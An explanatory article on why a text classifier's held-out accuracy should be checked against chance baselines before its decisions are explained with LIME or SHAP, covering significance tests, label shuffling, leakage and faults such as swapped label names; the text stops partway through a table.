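# Checking that a text classifier works before explaining its decisions

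## The classifier, its explanation and the argument from accuracy

A text classifier is a trained model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text. For example, a spam filter labels messages "spam" or "not spam", and another classifier might sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Text Classification* defines a text as anything from a single character to a full document. Many classifiers are too complex for anyone to see why a text received its label, so researchers have developed techniques for explaining individual decisions. People who use these techniques usually check first that the classifier works, meaning that it labels unseen texts correctly more often than someone could by guessing without reading them.

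Checking that a classifier is accurate before explaining its decisions makes it easy to infer that the explanation can be believed because the classifier is accurate. Whether that follows depends on what the check measures, what the explanation is made from, and what, if anything, connects the two.

### Training and scoring

Building a text classifier starts with labelled texts, and film reviews are a popular choice. *Text Classification with TensorFlow Estimators* uses the IMDb Large Movie Review Dataset, which has 25,000 reviews for training and a separate set for testing.

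The builder first turns each text into numbers. The simplest way is to make a table with one row per text and one column per word, where each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the text. This table doesn't record word order. Training then adjusts the model's internal settings until its outputs match the labels of the training texts as closely as the method allows. For a new text, the trained model returns a probability for each label and predicts the label with the highest probability.

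High accuracy on the training texts is little evidence that a classifier works, since a large enough model could memorise them all and still be unable to label new ones. The builder therefore sets some labelled texts aside. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct labels on texts that were not used to train the model or to select it. If someone trains twenty models and keeps the one that scores best on the set-aside texts, part of that score is due to luck, and only fresh texts can show how much. Comparing a classifier's predictions with the true labels in this way is a performance check.

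An accuracy figure also needs a baseline for comparison. If nine emails in ten are legitimate, a program that labels every email "not spam" is right 90% of the time without reading any of them. The accuracy attainable without reading the text is called the chance level. When it comes from always giving the most frequent label, it is usually called the majority-class baseline or the no-information rate. A classifier has to beat this figure by more than random variation in the test sample could produce.

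### What an explanation looks like

An explanation of a classifier's prediction states what in the input or the model produced that prediction. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) use the term for words or pictures that show a person how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. For texts, a common form is the attribution, which gives each word a score for its contribution to the prediction.

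Suppose a classifier gives the eight-word film review "The plot drags but the acting is superb" a 0.71 probability of being positive. An attribution for this decision might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Word | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|
| superb | +0.34 |
| acting | +0.05 |
| but | +0.02 |
| the | 0.00 |
| is | 0.00 |
| plot | −0.03 |
| drags | −0.22 |

A score above zero counts towards the label "positive", and a score below zero counts against it. Adding all the scores to 0.55, the value for an empty review, gives 0.71. The table therefore implies how the output would change if the review were different. Without "superb", the output should drop to 0.37 and the label should change to "negative". Without "drags", the output should rise to 0.93.

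Most readers will find this attribution sensible. If "the" had scored +0.34 and "superb" had scored zero, they would suspect a mistake but would find it hard to say whether it was in the classifier or in the table.

### How LIME obtains the scores

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which works without examining the classifier's internals. It makes many copies of the review and deletes words from each at random, a few from some copies and nearly all from others. It runs every copy through the classifier and records the probability, perhaps 0.28 for "the plot drags" and 0.95 for "the acting is superb". It then fits a small linear model to these probabilities, which adds a starting value and one weight for each word still present, and uses the weights as the words' scores.

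In symbols, LIME looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy z, and g(z′) is the small model's output for the same copy, where z′ is a row of ones and zeros marking which words remain. The factor π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original review and σ sets how fast the factor shrinks as D grows. Copies missing a word or two therefore count for more than copies missing almost everything. This makes the explanation "local", meaning that it describes the classifier's behaviour around one review and may not hold elsewhere. LIME also caps the number of words with nonzero weights to keep the list short. A cap of five would explain the two zeros in the table above.

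This procedure never uses the review's true label. ELI5's *TextExplainer*, a tutorial for a Python library with its own version of LIME, states that the small model learns from distorted texts, 5,000 by default, to predict the classifier's output, "not the true labels". LIME will therefore return a list of scored words whether the classifier is nearly always right or right half the time.

### A tutorial on clothing reviews

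*Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2018), a tutorial by the data scientist Shirin Glander, demonstrates the usual procedure from start to finish on 23,486 customer reviews of women's clothing. Glander labelled an item "liked" if the customer gave it five stars and "not liked" otherwise. This rule is strict enough that the first review in the data, which begins "Absolutely wonderful", counts as "not liked" because the customer gave four stars.

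Glander trained on 18,789 of the reviews and held back 4,697. Her classifier was a series of fifty small decision trees, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its results on the held-back reviews were as follows:

| | Classifier: not liked | Classifier: liked |
|---|---|---|
| Customer: not liked | 1,370 | 701 |
| Customer: liked | 421 | 2,205 |

That makes 3,575 correct labels, or 76.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.9% to 77.3%. The software also printed a no-information rate of 61.9%. Glander called the result "not a perfect score but good enough for me", added that the explanations interested her more, and went straight on to LIME. Curated SQL's *Explaining Text Classification Models With LIME* (2018) recommended the tutorial to the blog's readers with an excerpt that began at the sentence quoted here.

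The 61.9% no-information rate is wrong because Glander's code passes the predictions and the true labels in the wrong order. According to R Documentation's *Create a confusion matrix*, the manual page for the function she used, the predictions go first and the true labels second. The order doesn't affect the accuracy, but the function computes the no-information rate from the second argument. It therefore printed the share of reviews that the classifier had labelled "liked" (2,906 of 4,697). Customers had in fact liked 2,626 of the items, so always answering "liked" would have scored 55.9%. The results for her second model confirm the mistake, because the printed rate changed to 60.3% on the same test reviews, and a baseline that depends only on the true labels cannot change with the model. The error did no harm here, since the classifier's accuracy exceeded even the wrong baseline, which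 was six points too high. With other data, the same error could make the baseline too low.

Glander then used LIME to explain the classifier's decisions on four held-back reviews, with five words for each. Many of the highlighted words were stop words (very common words such as "the" and "and"), and she judged that they made little sense as grounds for a decision. So she built a second classifier, for which she removed the stop words, cut the remaining words down to their stems, and dropped any term found in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training reviews. This left 505 terms. She also allowed deeper trees and ten times as many of them. Accuracy rose to 77.5%, with 66 more reviews classified correctly. The highlighted words now made "much more sense" to her, and she concluded that the second model was "likely to be much better able to generalize to new reviews".

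This is a lot to conclude from four reviews. Held-out accuracy already measures how well a model does on new reviews from the same source, and it had risen by 1.4 percentage points. The disappearance of stop words from the explanations is also unsurprising, because the second classifier never received them.

Glander took the odd explanation to be an accurate description of a poor classifier. She may well have been right, but a sensible classifier with a misleading explanation would have produced the same odd words. We can't tell from those words or the 76.1% figure which case this was.

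Yet on her blog, Shirin's playgRound, she complains that practitioners usually choose models by accuracy or error and neglect why a model predicts what it does. The package description in CRAN's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, which covers the R version of LIME that she used, gives a similar motive, that accuracy is useful but cannot explain a specific prediction. Students follow the same order of work in *Session 4*, a set of online course materials on text classification, where they train and evaluate their models before turning to LIME and SHAP, another method for scoring words.

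### The argument in five steps

Glander never claims that her accuracy score vouches for her explanations. Someone who did want to rest the one on the other would need an argument along these lines:

1. Held-out accuracy exceeds chance by more than sampling error.
2. So the predictions carry information about the label.
3. So the classifier has picked up something in the texts that goes with the label.
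4. So it decides for reasons that belong to the task.
5. So the explanation produced for a decision shows those reasons.

"Reasons" here means whatever in the text or the model causes the output. The word does not imply that the model's fifty decision trees deliberate.

For the clothing reviews, the argument starts with a comparison of two percentages, 76.1 and 55.9. The next two claims are that a prediction of "liked" is some guide to whether the customer gave five stars, and that the classifier got this from the wording of the reviews. Step 4 adds that this wording is what customers say about the clothes, rather than something that just tends to accompany five stars. (Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier reached 94% with the help of words like "Posting", which came from the message headers.) Step 5 is about the output of a different program, LIME. The claim is that the words LIME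 highlighted are the ones the classifier used, a property that researchers call faithfulness. Because each "so" introduces something that the previous line doesn't mention, each step needs its own evidence.

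## What counts as accuracy above chance

Step 1 of the argument is that held-out accuracy exceeds chance by more than sampling error. To check this, the builder needs the accuracy expected from guessing, a margin for sampling error, and test texts that the classifier really hasn't seen.

### Three ways of guessing

Someone who labels texts without reading them can decide only how often to give each label. Suppose there are K labels, and label k belongs to a share pₖ of the texts. If the guesser gives label k to a random share qₖ of the texts, the guess and the truth will both be k for a share qₖpₖ. The expected accuracy is the sum over all labels:

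q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_K·p_K

The usual baselines come from different choices of q.

| Way of guessing | Expected accuracy | Two labels, split 50/50 | Two labels, split 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every label equally often | 1/K | 50% | 50% |
| Proportional: each label as often as it occurs | p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K² | 50% | 82% |
| Majority class: always the most frequent label | the largest pₖ | 50% | 90% |

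The sum is a weighted average of the shares p₁ to p_K, so it can't exceed the largest share. No way of guessing therefore has a higher expected accuracy than the majority-class baseline, which makes this the safest baseline to compare a classifier's accuracy with. Uniform guessing is a poor standard for imbalanced data because other guessing methods can beat it without reading any text. With a 90/10 split, proportional guessing beats it by 32 points.

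### A useful classifier that loses to a constant answer

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test texts are positive, and a classifier produces these results:

| | Classifier: positive | Classifier: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 70 | 30 |
| Truly negative | 90 | 810 |

The classifier labels 880 of the 1,000 texts correctly, which is 88%. Always answering "negative" would score 90%. Compared with that constant answer, the classifier gets 70 more positives right and 90 more negatives wrong.

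Yet the classifier clearly does better than chance. Of the 160 texts it flags, 70 (44%) are positive, compared with 10% of all the texts. Randomly shuffling the true labels among the texts would make about 16 of those 160 positive on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. So a classifier can be less accurate than the majority-class baseline and still make predictions that carry a good deal of information about the label.

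Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It is the share of texts the classifier gets right within each label, averaged over the labels. Here that is ½ × (70/100 + 810/900) = ½ × (0.70 + 0.90) = 80%. A guesser who calls a share q of the texts positive will be right on a share q of the positives and 1 − q of the negatives, which average 50% whatever q is, even if every text gets the same label. *Bayesian Mixed-Effects Inference on Classification Performance in Hierarchical Data Sets* (Brodersen, Mathys and colleagues, 2012) recommends estimating balanced accuracy alongside accuracy, because plain accuracy on imbalanced data can make an algorithm look better than chance when it is not.

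Another common measure is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for agreement between two people labelling the same items:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed accuracy, and pₑ is the accuracy expected from random guessing that gives each label as often as the classifier does. The classifier calls 16% of the texts positive, so pₑ = 0.16 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.772, and κ = (0.88 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772) = 0.47. A kappa of 0 means the classifier is no more accurate than such guessing, and 1 means that every label is right. A classifier that gives every text the same label has a kappa of 0.

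Kappa changes with the mix of labels even when the classifier stays the same, so kappas from test sets with different mixes are not comparable. On a test set with 500 positives and 500 negatives, a classifier that correctly labels 70% of the positives and 90% of the negatives has a kappa of 0.60. Its balanced accuracy is still 80%. Balanced and plain accuracy differ little when the mix is nearly even. For example, Glander's first clothing classifier has a balanced accuracy of 75.1% and a plain accuracy of 76.1%.

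### Allowing for luck

A guesser can beat the baseline by luck, and this happens more easily when there are few test texts. If each of n guesses is right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least k correct answers is

P(X ≥ k) = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n answers are right. The binomial test uses this probability as its p-value. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

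On a balanced test set with two labels, an accuracy of 58% is stronger evidence that a classifier beats chance when the test set is larger. With 50 texts, 58% means 29 correct answers, and the formula gives a p-value of 0.16. This is weak evidence, because about one in six classifiers that guessed by coin toss would do at least as well. With 200 texts, 58% means 116 correct answers, and the p-value falls to 0.014, or about one in seventy, which is fair evidence.

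The p-value is not the probability that the classifier is guessing. Brodersen and colleagues calculate a closer measure, the "infraliminal probability", which is the probability that the true accuracy is at or below chance given the test results. Calculating it requires an assumption about how likely each accuracy was before the test. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally likely, the infraliminal probability is 13% for 29 correct answers out of 50 and 1.2% for 116 out of 200.

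On imbalanced data, the baseline accuracy p should be the majority-class share rather than one half. Glander's accuracy of 76.1% is about 28 standard errors above her true baseline of 55.9%, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

The binomial test also assumes that the classifier's successes on different test texts are independent. Brodersen and colleagues consider this easy to justify when the builder splits the data only once. It is harder to justify when the texts come in clusters, as in their example of training a separate spam filter for each user. Pooling everyone's emails into one accuracy figure ignores the differences between users, and someone with thousands of emails can dominate the result.

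Cross-validation also breaks the assumption. In ten-fold cross-validation, the builder divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been tested once. Each text therefore helps to train the models that label the others. Lecture slides from NIMH, the US National Institute of Mental Health, call the binomial test "definitely invalid" for cross-validation. Repeating the procedure with new divisions doesn't add evidence as new texts would. *A high-precision synchronization and centroid-based framework for single-trial decoding*, which classifies brain recordings into three equally common types, therefore counts each participant's 300 recordings only once. Beating chance at the 5% level then requires 115 correct answers, or 38.3%, where guessing would average 33.3%.

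### High accuracy on pure noise

A classifier can score well above chance by luck, even on data with no pattern to find. In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) generated 100 data sets of random numbers and divided each at random into two classes. They then ran three kinds of classifier with ten-fold cross-validation on samples of 24 to 500 items. With fewer than 100 items, some accuracies reached 70%. With four classes, where uniform guessing gets 25%, some reached 50%.

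Changing the cross-validation procedure did not solve the problem. Five folds gave much the same results as ten, and testing on one item at a time made the accuracies vary more. Repeating the whole cross-validation 5 or 20 times hardly reduced the variation between data sets. Combrisson and Jerbi also tried real brain data from eight people, recorded before the event that the labels described, so the data could not have helped a classifier predict the labels. Small samples again produced accuracies well above 50%.

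They used the binomial formula to work out how high an accuracy has to be before it counts as significant:

| Items classified | Two classes, p < 0.05 | Two classes, p < 0.001 | Four classes, p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.0% | 85.0% | 40.0% |
| 40 | 62.5% | 75.0% | 37.5% |
| 100 | 58.0% | 65.0% | 32.0% |
| 200 | 56.0% | 61.0% | 30.0% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 57.0% | 28.2% |

An accuracy has to exceed these figures, not just equal them. For example, 58 correct answers out of 100 gives a p-value of 0.067, while 59 gives a p-value of 0.044. At the 5% level, up to five in every hundred noise data sets will still pass.

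The binomial calculation applies equally to texts, although these experiments concern brain signals, because it uses only the number of items and the chance of a correct guess. It can also lead researchers to reject a classifier. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* applied the same thresholds to brain recordings and found that the classifier did not exceed chance on external validation samples.

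### Shuffling the labels

The label-permutation test replaces the formula with an experiment. It estimates what the same training procedure would score on the same texts if the labels had nothing to do with them:

1. Train the classifier on the real labels and record its accuracy on the test texts.
2. Shuffle the labels among the texts, so that each label occurs as often as before but in random places.
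3. Train a new classifier on the shuffled labels and score it against the shuffled labels of the test texts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say B times.
5. Count how many of the shuffled runs scored at least as high as the real one. If that number is C, the p-value is (C + 1) / (B + 1).

If 12 of 1,000 shuffled runs match or beat the real accuracy, the p-value is 13/1,001, or 0.013. The calculation adds 1 to both counts to include the real labelling. If the labels have nothing to do with the texts, the real order is just one more random order, so it belongs in the count. Including it also prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify. According to the manual page for *sklearn.model_selection.permutation_test_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles. With the default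 of 100 shuffles, that is just under 0.01.

*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes shuffling the labels as a test of whether the classifier has found a real class structure in the data. It also proposes a different test that shuffles features within each class. Each run with shuffled labels has to repeat every step that uses the labels, including any selection of words or settings, or it won't have the same opportunities to fit noise as the real run. This takes a lot of computing. *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task*, a study of brain recordings, reran its full procedure on shuffled labels only for the comparisons with six classes and used binomial thresholds elsewhere.

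Combrisson and Jerbi compared the binomial formula with permutation on their random data, using 10,000 shuffles for each sample size. Permutation gave slightly stricter thresholds for small samples and nearly the same ones for large samples. They consider permutation safer for samples of fewer than 100 items, because cross-validated accuracies from so few items can depart substantially from the binomial formula.

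The builder still has to choose a suitable score. In the example with 100 positives in 1,000 texts, a classifier trained on shuffled labels would often learn to answer "negative" nearly every time and reach close to 90% accuracy. The useful classifier's 88% would then look no better than chance. With balanced accuracy, the shuffled runs would cluster around 50%, and the useful classifier's 80% would be clearly higher.

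In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) used shuffled labels to check a set of probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a text) as input instead of the text. These probes had to tell whether five documents supplied with a question answered it, failed to answer it, or contradicted one another. Huq and colleagues built three versions of each question, one for each label, so the labels are equally common and chance accuracy is one third under all three baselines.

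Probes trained on the real labels had accuracies from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 language models. For 13 of these models, Huq and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to an average of 0.332, with a standard deviation of 0.013. Guessing on their 1,435 test items would produce a standard deviation of about 0.012, so the probes trained on shuffled labels behaved almost exactly like random guessing. The researchers report no p-value, but one is hardly necessary, because even the weakest probe's accuracy of 0.69 is 15 standard deviations above the average for its own shuffled runs.

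### Significantly above chance and well above chance

A classifier's accuracy can be significantly above chance but only slightly above it. Huq and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on the word frequencies of the same questions and documents, and it scored 35.6%. If we treat the 1,435 test items as independent, this is significantly above one third, with a p-value of about 0.04. Huq and colleagues describe the score as near chance, which is also correct, since the classifier labelled about 33 more items correctly than we would expect from guessing.

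The margin above chance needed for significance shrinks with the square root of the number of test texts. On 25,000 texts split evenly between two labels, an accuracy of 50.6% is significantly above chance, but explaining that classifier's decisions would mean explaining a program that is wrong almost half the time.

A confidence interval is more informative here because it shows both the size of the margin and its uncertainty. For 58% on 50 texts, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 71%, which includes both chance and some respectable accuracies. For 58% on 200 texts, it runs from 51% to 65%, so the classifier is probably better than chance, though perhaps only slightly. A significance test can't determine how far above chance is far enough, because that depends on what people want the classifier for.

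### Test texts that are not really unseen

All these calculations assume that the accuracy figure is a fair estimate of accuracy on new texts. Leakage, where training uses information that would not be available for new texts, makes the estimate too high. A 2023 review by Kapoor and Narayanan found that leakage had affected at least 294 publications in 17 disciplines.

Duplicate texts can raise accuracy above chance. Suppose that 40 of 200 balanced test texts are copies of training texts, and that the classifier has memorised its training texts but learned nothing else. It will get the 40 copies right and about half of the other 160, for an accuracy of 60% and a binomial p-value of 0.003. The label-permutation test won't reveal the problem either, because shuffling the labels text by text gives many of the copies different labels from their originals. The shuffled runs therefore lose the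 benefit of memorisation, and the real accuracy looks high by comparison.

Several texts by one author can have a similar effect. If a customer has written thirty mostly positive reviews, and some are in the training set and others in the test set, a classifier can score well by recognising the customer's phrasing. It will do worse on reviews by customers whose reviews it wasn't trained on. Keeping all of an author's texts on the same side of the split prevents this. Huq and colleagues similarly kept the three versions of each question together. scikit-learn also has an option to shuffle labels only within groups, such as the texts of one author. The customer's reviews then keep their mostly positive labels in every shuffled run, so a classifier can still score well on them by recognising the author, and the real classifier has to beat that score.

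Selecting a model by its test score, such as keeping the best of twenty, inflates the reported accuracy even when no text appears twice. If all twenty are guessing on 200 balanced test texts and their errors are independent, the best will score between 56% and 57% on average, and there is a 54% chance that at least one will exceed Combrisson and Jerbi's 56% threshold. A message on the scikit-learn mailing list, *Permutation-test-score* (2017), warns against choosing the best of several models and then reporting its permutation p-value without a correction. The usual solution is to make such choices on a third set of texts, called a validation set. Huq and colleagues used validation data to pick the best of many layers in each language model, then scored that layer on the test data.

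Another difficulty with language models is contamination, which occurs when the data used to test a model was also in its training data. Developers pretrain these models on enormous collections of text, largely from the web, which may include the test benchmark. Film reviews are an obvious risk because websites publish them next to their star ratings. Someone who builds a classifier on top of such a model can carefully separate training texts from test texts and still test it on reviews that were in the pretraining data, possibly with their ratings. Often the builder can't check for this because they have no access to that data.

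One way to estimate the risk is a method called Min-K%, which averages the log probabilities of the words in a text that the language model gives the lowest probabilities. If even these words have fairly high probabilities, the text was probably in the model's pretraining data, though an easy or formulaic text could produce the same result.

Huq and colleagues took their questions from three public collections that a language model could well have encountered. To prevent the problem, they replaced the names in the documents with substitutes, consistently across the whole data set. They then checked the replacements by asking the models the questions without any documents. Scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.36, and the researchers concluded that the models could not reliably recall the substituted answers.

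That check is weaker than it looks, because the three versions of a question are identical without the documents. If the score covers all three, as the comparison with one third implies, a model that responds the same way each time can be right on at most one of them, whatever it has memorised. So a score near one third would be unsurprising even from a contaminated model. The substitution protects better against contamination, because a model can't have memorised an altered answer from texts written before anyone altered it.

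## Why performance is checked before explanation

LIME doesn't use the true labels, so it will score the words even for a classifier that doesn't work. Suppose a program sets the probability of "positive" to 1% per letter, so "The plot drags but the acting is superb", which has 32 letters, gets 0.32. LIME would give "acting" and "superb" +0.06 each because they have six letters, and a reader shown just those two words would have no reason to suspect the classifier. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that such methods can produce a description that seems meaningful but "do not indicate whether something is amiss".

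Comparing the program's predictions with a few hundred true labels would expose it in minutes. This is the practical case for checking performance first.

### Faults that the check reveals

Letter-counting classifiers are rare, but ordinary mistakes in setting up a classifier can do as much damage. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts such faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model's parameters, or the inputs at prediction time. Its experiments use images, but text classifiers have similar faults.

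Many text classifiers consist of a pretrained language model with a small new layer on top, which converts the model's internal numbers into a score for each label. This layer starts with random weights. If the builder forgets to train it, or a bug resets it after training, the classifier still outputs probabilities, but its accuracy on balanced data will usually be near 50%. The probabilities still change when words are deleted, so LIME still highlights words.

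A tokenizer splits text into words or pieces of words and replaces each with a number, which the model uses to look up what it learned about that piece. If the tokenizer doesn't match the model, the number for "superb" might lead to the entry for "Tuesday". The explanation will still show "superb" next to its score, because the software displays the original text.

Many models accept only a limited number of tokens, and the software often cuts off longer inputs without an error message. Suppose 30% of reviews are too long, and accuracy on these falls from 88% to 60% because the verdict at the end is cut off. Overall accuracy is then 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 60% = 79.6%. This is far above chance, so the builder will notice the fault only by comparing the result with the 88% they expected. Truncation can also make LIME's explanations confusing. When LIME deletes words near the beginning, later words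 move up into the part that the model receives, so a word that played no part in the original decision can get a score.

A classifier numbers its labels, and a separate list gives each number a name, such as "negative" for 0 and "positive" for 1. If someone reverses these two names, every prediction gets the wrong one. The classifier's accuracy on 1,000 reviews would then be 12% instead of 88%.

The swap also reverses the sign of every attribution. Where the correct probability of "positive" is f, the software now reports 1 − f. LIME looks for the small model g with the lowest squared error, and (f − g)² is equal to ((1 − f) − (1 − g))², so the best small model for the swapped output is 1 − g. Its starting value is one minus the old one, and each weight changes sign. The film review from earlier would produce these results:

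| | Correct names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| superb | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| acting | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| but | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| plot | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| drags | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Someone who saw only the explanation would see that the classifier called the review negative mainly because of the word "superb". They might conclude that it had learned nothing, or speculate about sarcasm. The accuracy suggests a simpler cause. On 1,000 balanced reviews, 12% is about 24 standard deviations below the 50% expected from guessing, and a classifier can't be wrong that consistently without information about the labels. Correcting the list restores the 88% accuracy without retraining.

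Swapped label names are harder to recognise with three labels than with two. Suppose the labels are equally common, and the classifier gets 88% of each right and splits its errors evenly between the other two. If someone swaps two of the names, accuracy on those two labels drops to 6% each, and overall accuracy is (88 + 6 + 6)/3 = 33.3%, the same as random guessing. A table of predicted against true labels would reveal the swap.

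The performance check can't reveal a fault that affects the training and test labels in the same way. If someone swapped the label names before splitting the data, both sets will be wrong, and the classifier will still score 88%.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

In the swapped pipeline, deleting "superb" raises the reported probability of "positive". The attribution is therefore right about the software, but it would be a mistake to infer that reviewers use "superb" for films they dislike. The same scores can be right as an explanation of the model and wrong as an explanation of how text relates to labels in the world.

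*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) illustrates the two aims with different users. Applicants who want to know why a model made a prediction about them need an explanation of the model. A biologist who trains a model to find out which genes drive a process wants to learn about the biology.

Interventional and observational SHAP calculate scores differently. Both estimate Shapley values, which measure how much adding a feature to a partial input changes the model's output, averaged over all the orders in which features could be added. To run the model on a partial input, SHAP has to fill in the missing features. The interventional version does this without regard to the features already present, while the observational version uses values that tend to occur with those features.

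Suppose "special" and "effects" nearly always appear together in film reviews, and a classifier uses only "effects". Interventional Shapley values give "special" a score of zero because the classifier doesn't use it. Observational values give it some credit because a review that contains "special" probably also contains "effects". In the experiments of *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, interventional values were the better guide to changing a model's prediction, while observational values recovered more of the truly relevant features when the model used only a few of its inputs.

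Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, separate errors in a model from errors in its explanation. Predictive accuracy is how well the model approximates the relationships in the data, and test-set accuracy is one measure of it. Descriptive accuracy, which is close to what other researchers call faithfulness, is how well an interpretation method captures what the model has learned. Descriptive accuracy is enough for a claim about the model, but a claim about the world also needs predictive accuracy, since a perfect description of a model that learned the wrong relationships will repeat the model's mistakes.

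Average accuracy may not be enough. Murdoch and colleagues point out that errors may be concentrated in one class, and they advise against trusting interpretations of a model that changes dramatically when trained on slightly less data.

To show how a poor fit distorts an explanation, Molnar and colleagues trained three models on data from a known formula, Y = X₁² + X₂ − 5X₁X₂, plus random noise. A linear regression was too simple for the formula and had high error on both training and test data. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had low training error but much higher test error. A support vector machine (a model that can fit smooth curves) had low error on both. They then plotted how each model's average prediction changed with each input. The support vector machine's curves came closest to those of the true formula. The linear model's plots were straight lines even where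 the true relationship was curved, and the forest's curves were noisy.

An explanation of a model can also explain the data. According to *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), as a model's predicted probabilities approach the true probabilities of the labels, its observational Shapley values approach an explanation of how the information in the data relates to those labels. This holds only in the limit of an optimal model, and a score of 60% where chance is 50% doesn't show that a classifier is close to optimal.

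### Twenty features that predict nothing

Another simulation by Molnar and colleagues separates the two targets completely. They generated 20 features and an outcome to predict, all independent uniform random numbers. The best possible prediction was therefore the outcome's average, whatever the features were. They trained a regression model with the default settings of xgboost, a library that builds a series of decision trees like the one in Glander's classifier. The training set was small, and the model overfitted, meaning it learned accidental patterns that wouldn't recur in new data.

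The researchers measured each feature's importance in two ways. SHAP importance is the average size of a feature's contributions to the predictions. Permutation importance is the increase in the model's error when one feature's values are shuffled among the test cases. SHAP importance showed all the features the model used, but permutation importance showed that no feature was relevant on the test data.

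Both answers are correct. The trees do use these features, and changing a feature's value can change the prediction, which is what SHAP measures. To see why permutation importance is zero, write Y for the target and f(X) for the prediction. Because they are independent on new data, the model's expected squared error is

Var(Y) + Var(f(X)) + (E[Y] − E[f(X)])²

where Var is the variance and E the average. Shuffling a feature has no effect on the first term. It has no effect on the other two either, since the features are independent of one another and the shuffled data therefore has the same distribution as the original. The expected error stays the same, although individual predictions change. The formula also shows that the model would do better without the features, because always predicting the average would reduce the second and third terms to zero.

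*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) explains such results by distinguishing two ways a feature can be irrelevant. A feature is functionally irrelevant if the model's output never depends on it. It is conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about the target once the other features are known. The paper proves that the two definitions coincide if, among other conditions, the model's function fully determines the target and the other features don't determine the feature in question. In the simulation, the function determines nothing about the target, so a feature can be relevant in one sense and irrelevant in the other. The paper therefore advises against benchmarking importance methods against each other unless they address the same kind of relevance.

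Suppose someone trains a classifier on a small set of reviews labeled by coin toss. A list of the words that most influence its decisions could be accurate, but it would reflect chance patterns in the labels rather than differences between good and bad reviews. Readers could detect this problem by checking the classifier's held-out accuracy, which would be about 50%.

A poor model can also give low importance to a feature that could be very important to a good one. For this reason, scikit-learn's manual page *Permutation feature importance* tells users to evaluate the model on held-out data before computing importances. Its worked example predicts the progression of diabetes with a validation R² of 0.356, where 1 is perfect prediction and always predicting the average scores about 0. The page calls this "significantly larger than the chance level" and then lists the features that are most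 predictive in the model. The model leaves almost two thirds of the variation unexplained, so a feature missing from that list could still matter a good deal.

### Explaining a classifier because it fails

One objection to checking performance first is that failing models are often the ones that most need explaining. Someone whose classifier scores 55% already knows it is bad and wants to know why. According to *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021), engineers and scientists are the main users of explanations in practice, and they use them mostly for debugging. If they had to wait for a good accuracy figure, they couldn't use explanations to find out why a model was failing.

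A good objection to requiring the performance check first is that an explanation can help locate a fault that the accuracy figure only detects. For example, if deleting the last paragraph of long reviews never changes the output, the software is probably truncating them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical imaging model that predicted expert-chosen concepts from X-rays, then used them to assess knee osteoarthritis. Letting experts correct the predicted concepts significantly improved the model's performance.

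However, experiments that used attributions for debugging have been less encouraging. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels for a classifier of birds and dogs. The attributions for a mislabelled image looked much the same as those from a model trained with the correct label, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. The attributions would therefore have helped little in finding the bad labels.

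The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and attributions, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median ratings under three attribution methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model, and 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on mislabelled examples. Participants also firmly rejected a model whose top layer had been reset to random weights. For both faulty models, they relied mainly on the wrong predictions and seldom on the attributions, so they were in effect doing a small performance check. The researchers caution that people might behave differently on a task less familiar than recognising dogs.

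In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) removed that clue. They wanted to know whether explanations could expose a poor text classifier when nobody has labelled data to test it with. For each of two data sets, they trained a good classifier and a worse one:

| Texts | Good classifier (F1) | Worse classifier (F1) | How they made it worse |
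|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 0.90 | 0.81 | One pass through the training data instead of eight |
| Scientific abstracts in computer science, mathematics or physics | 0.94 | 0.85 | Training on one narrow subtopic per subject |

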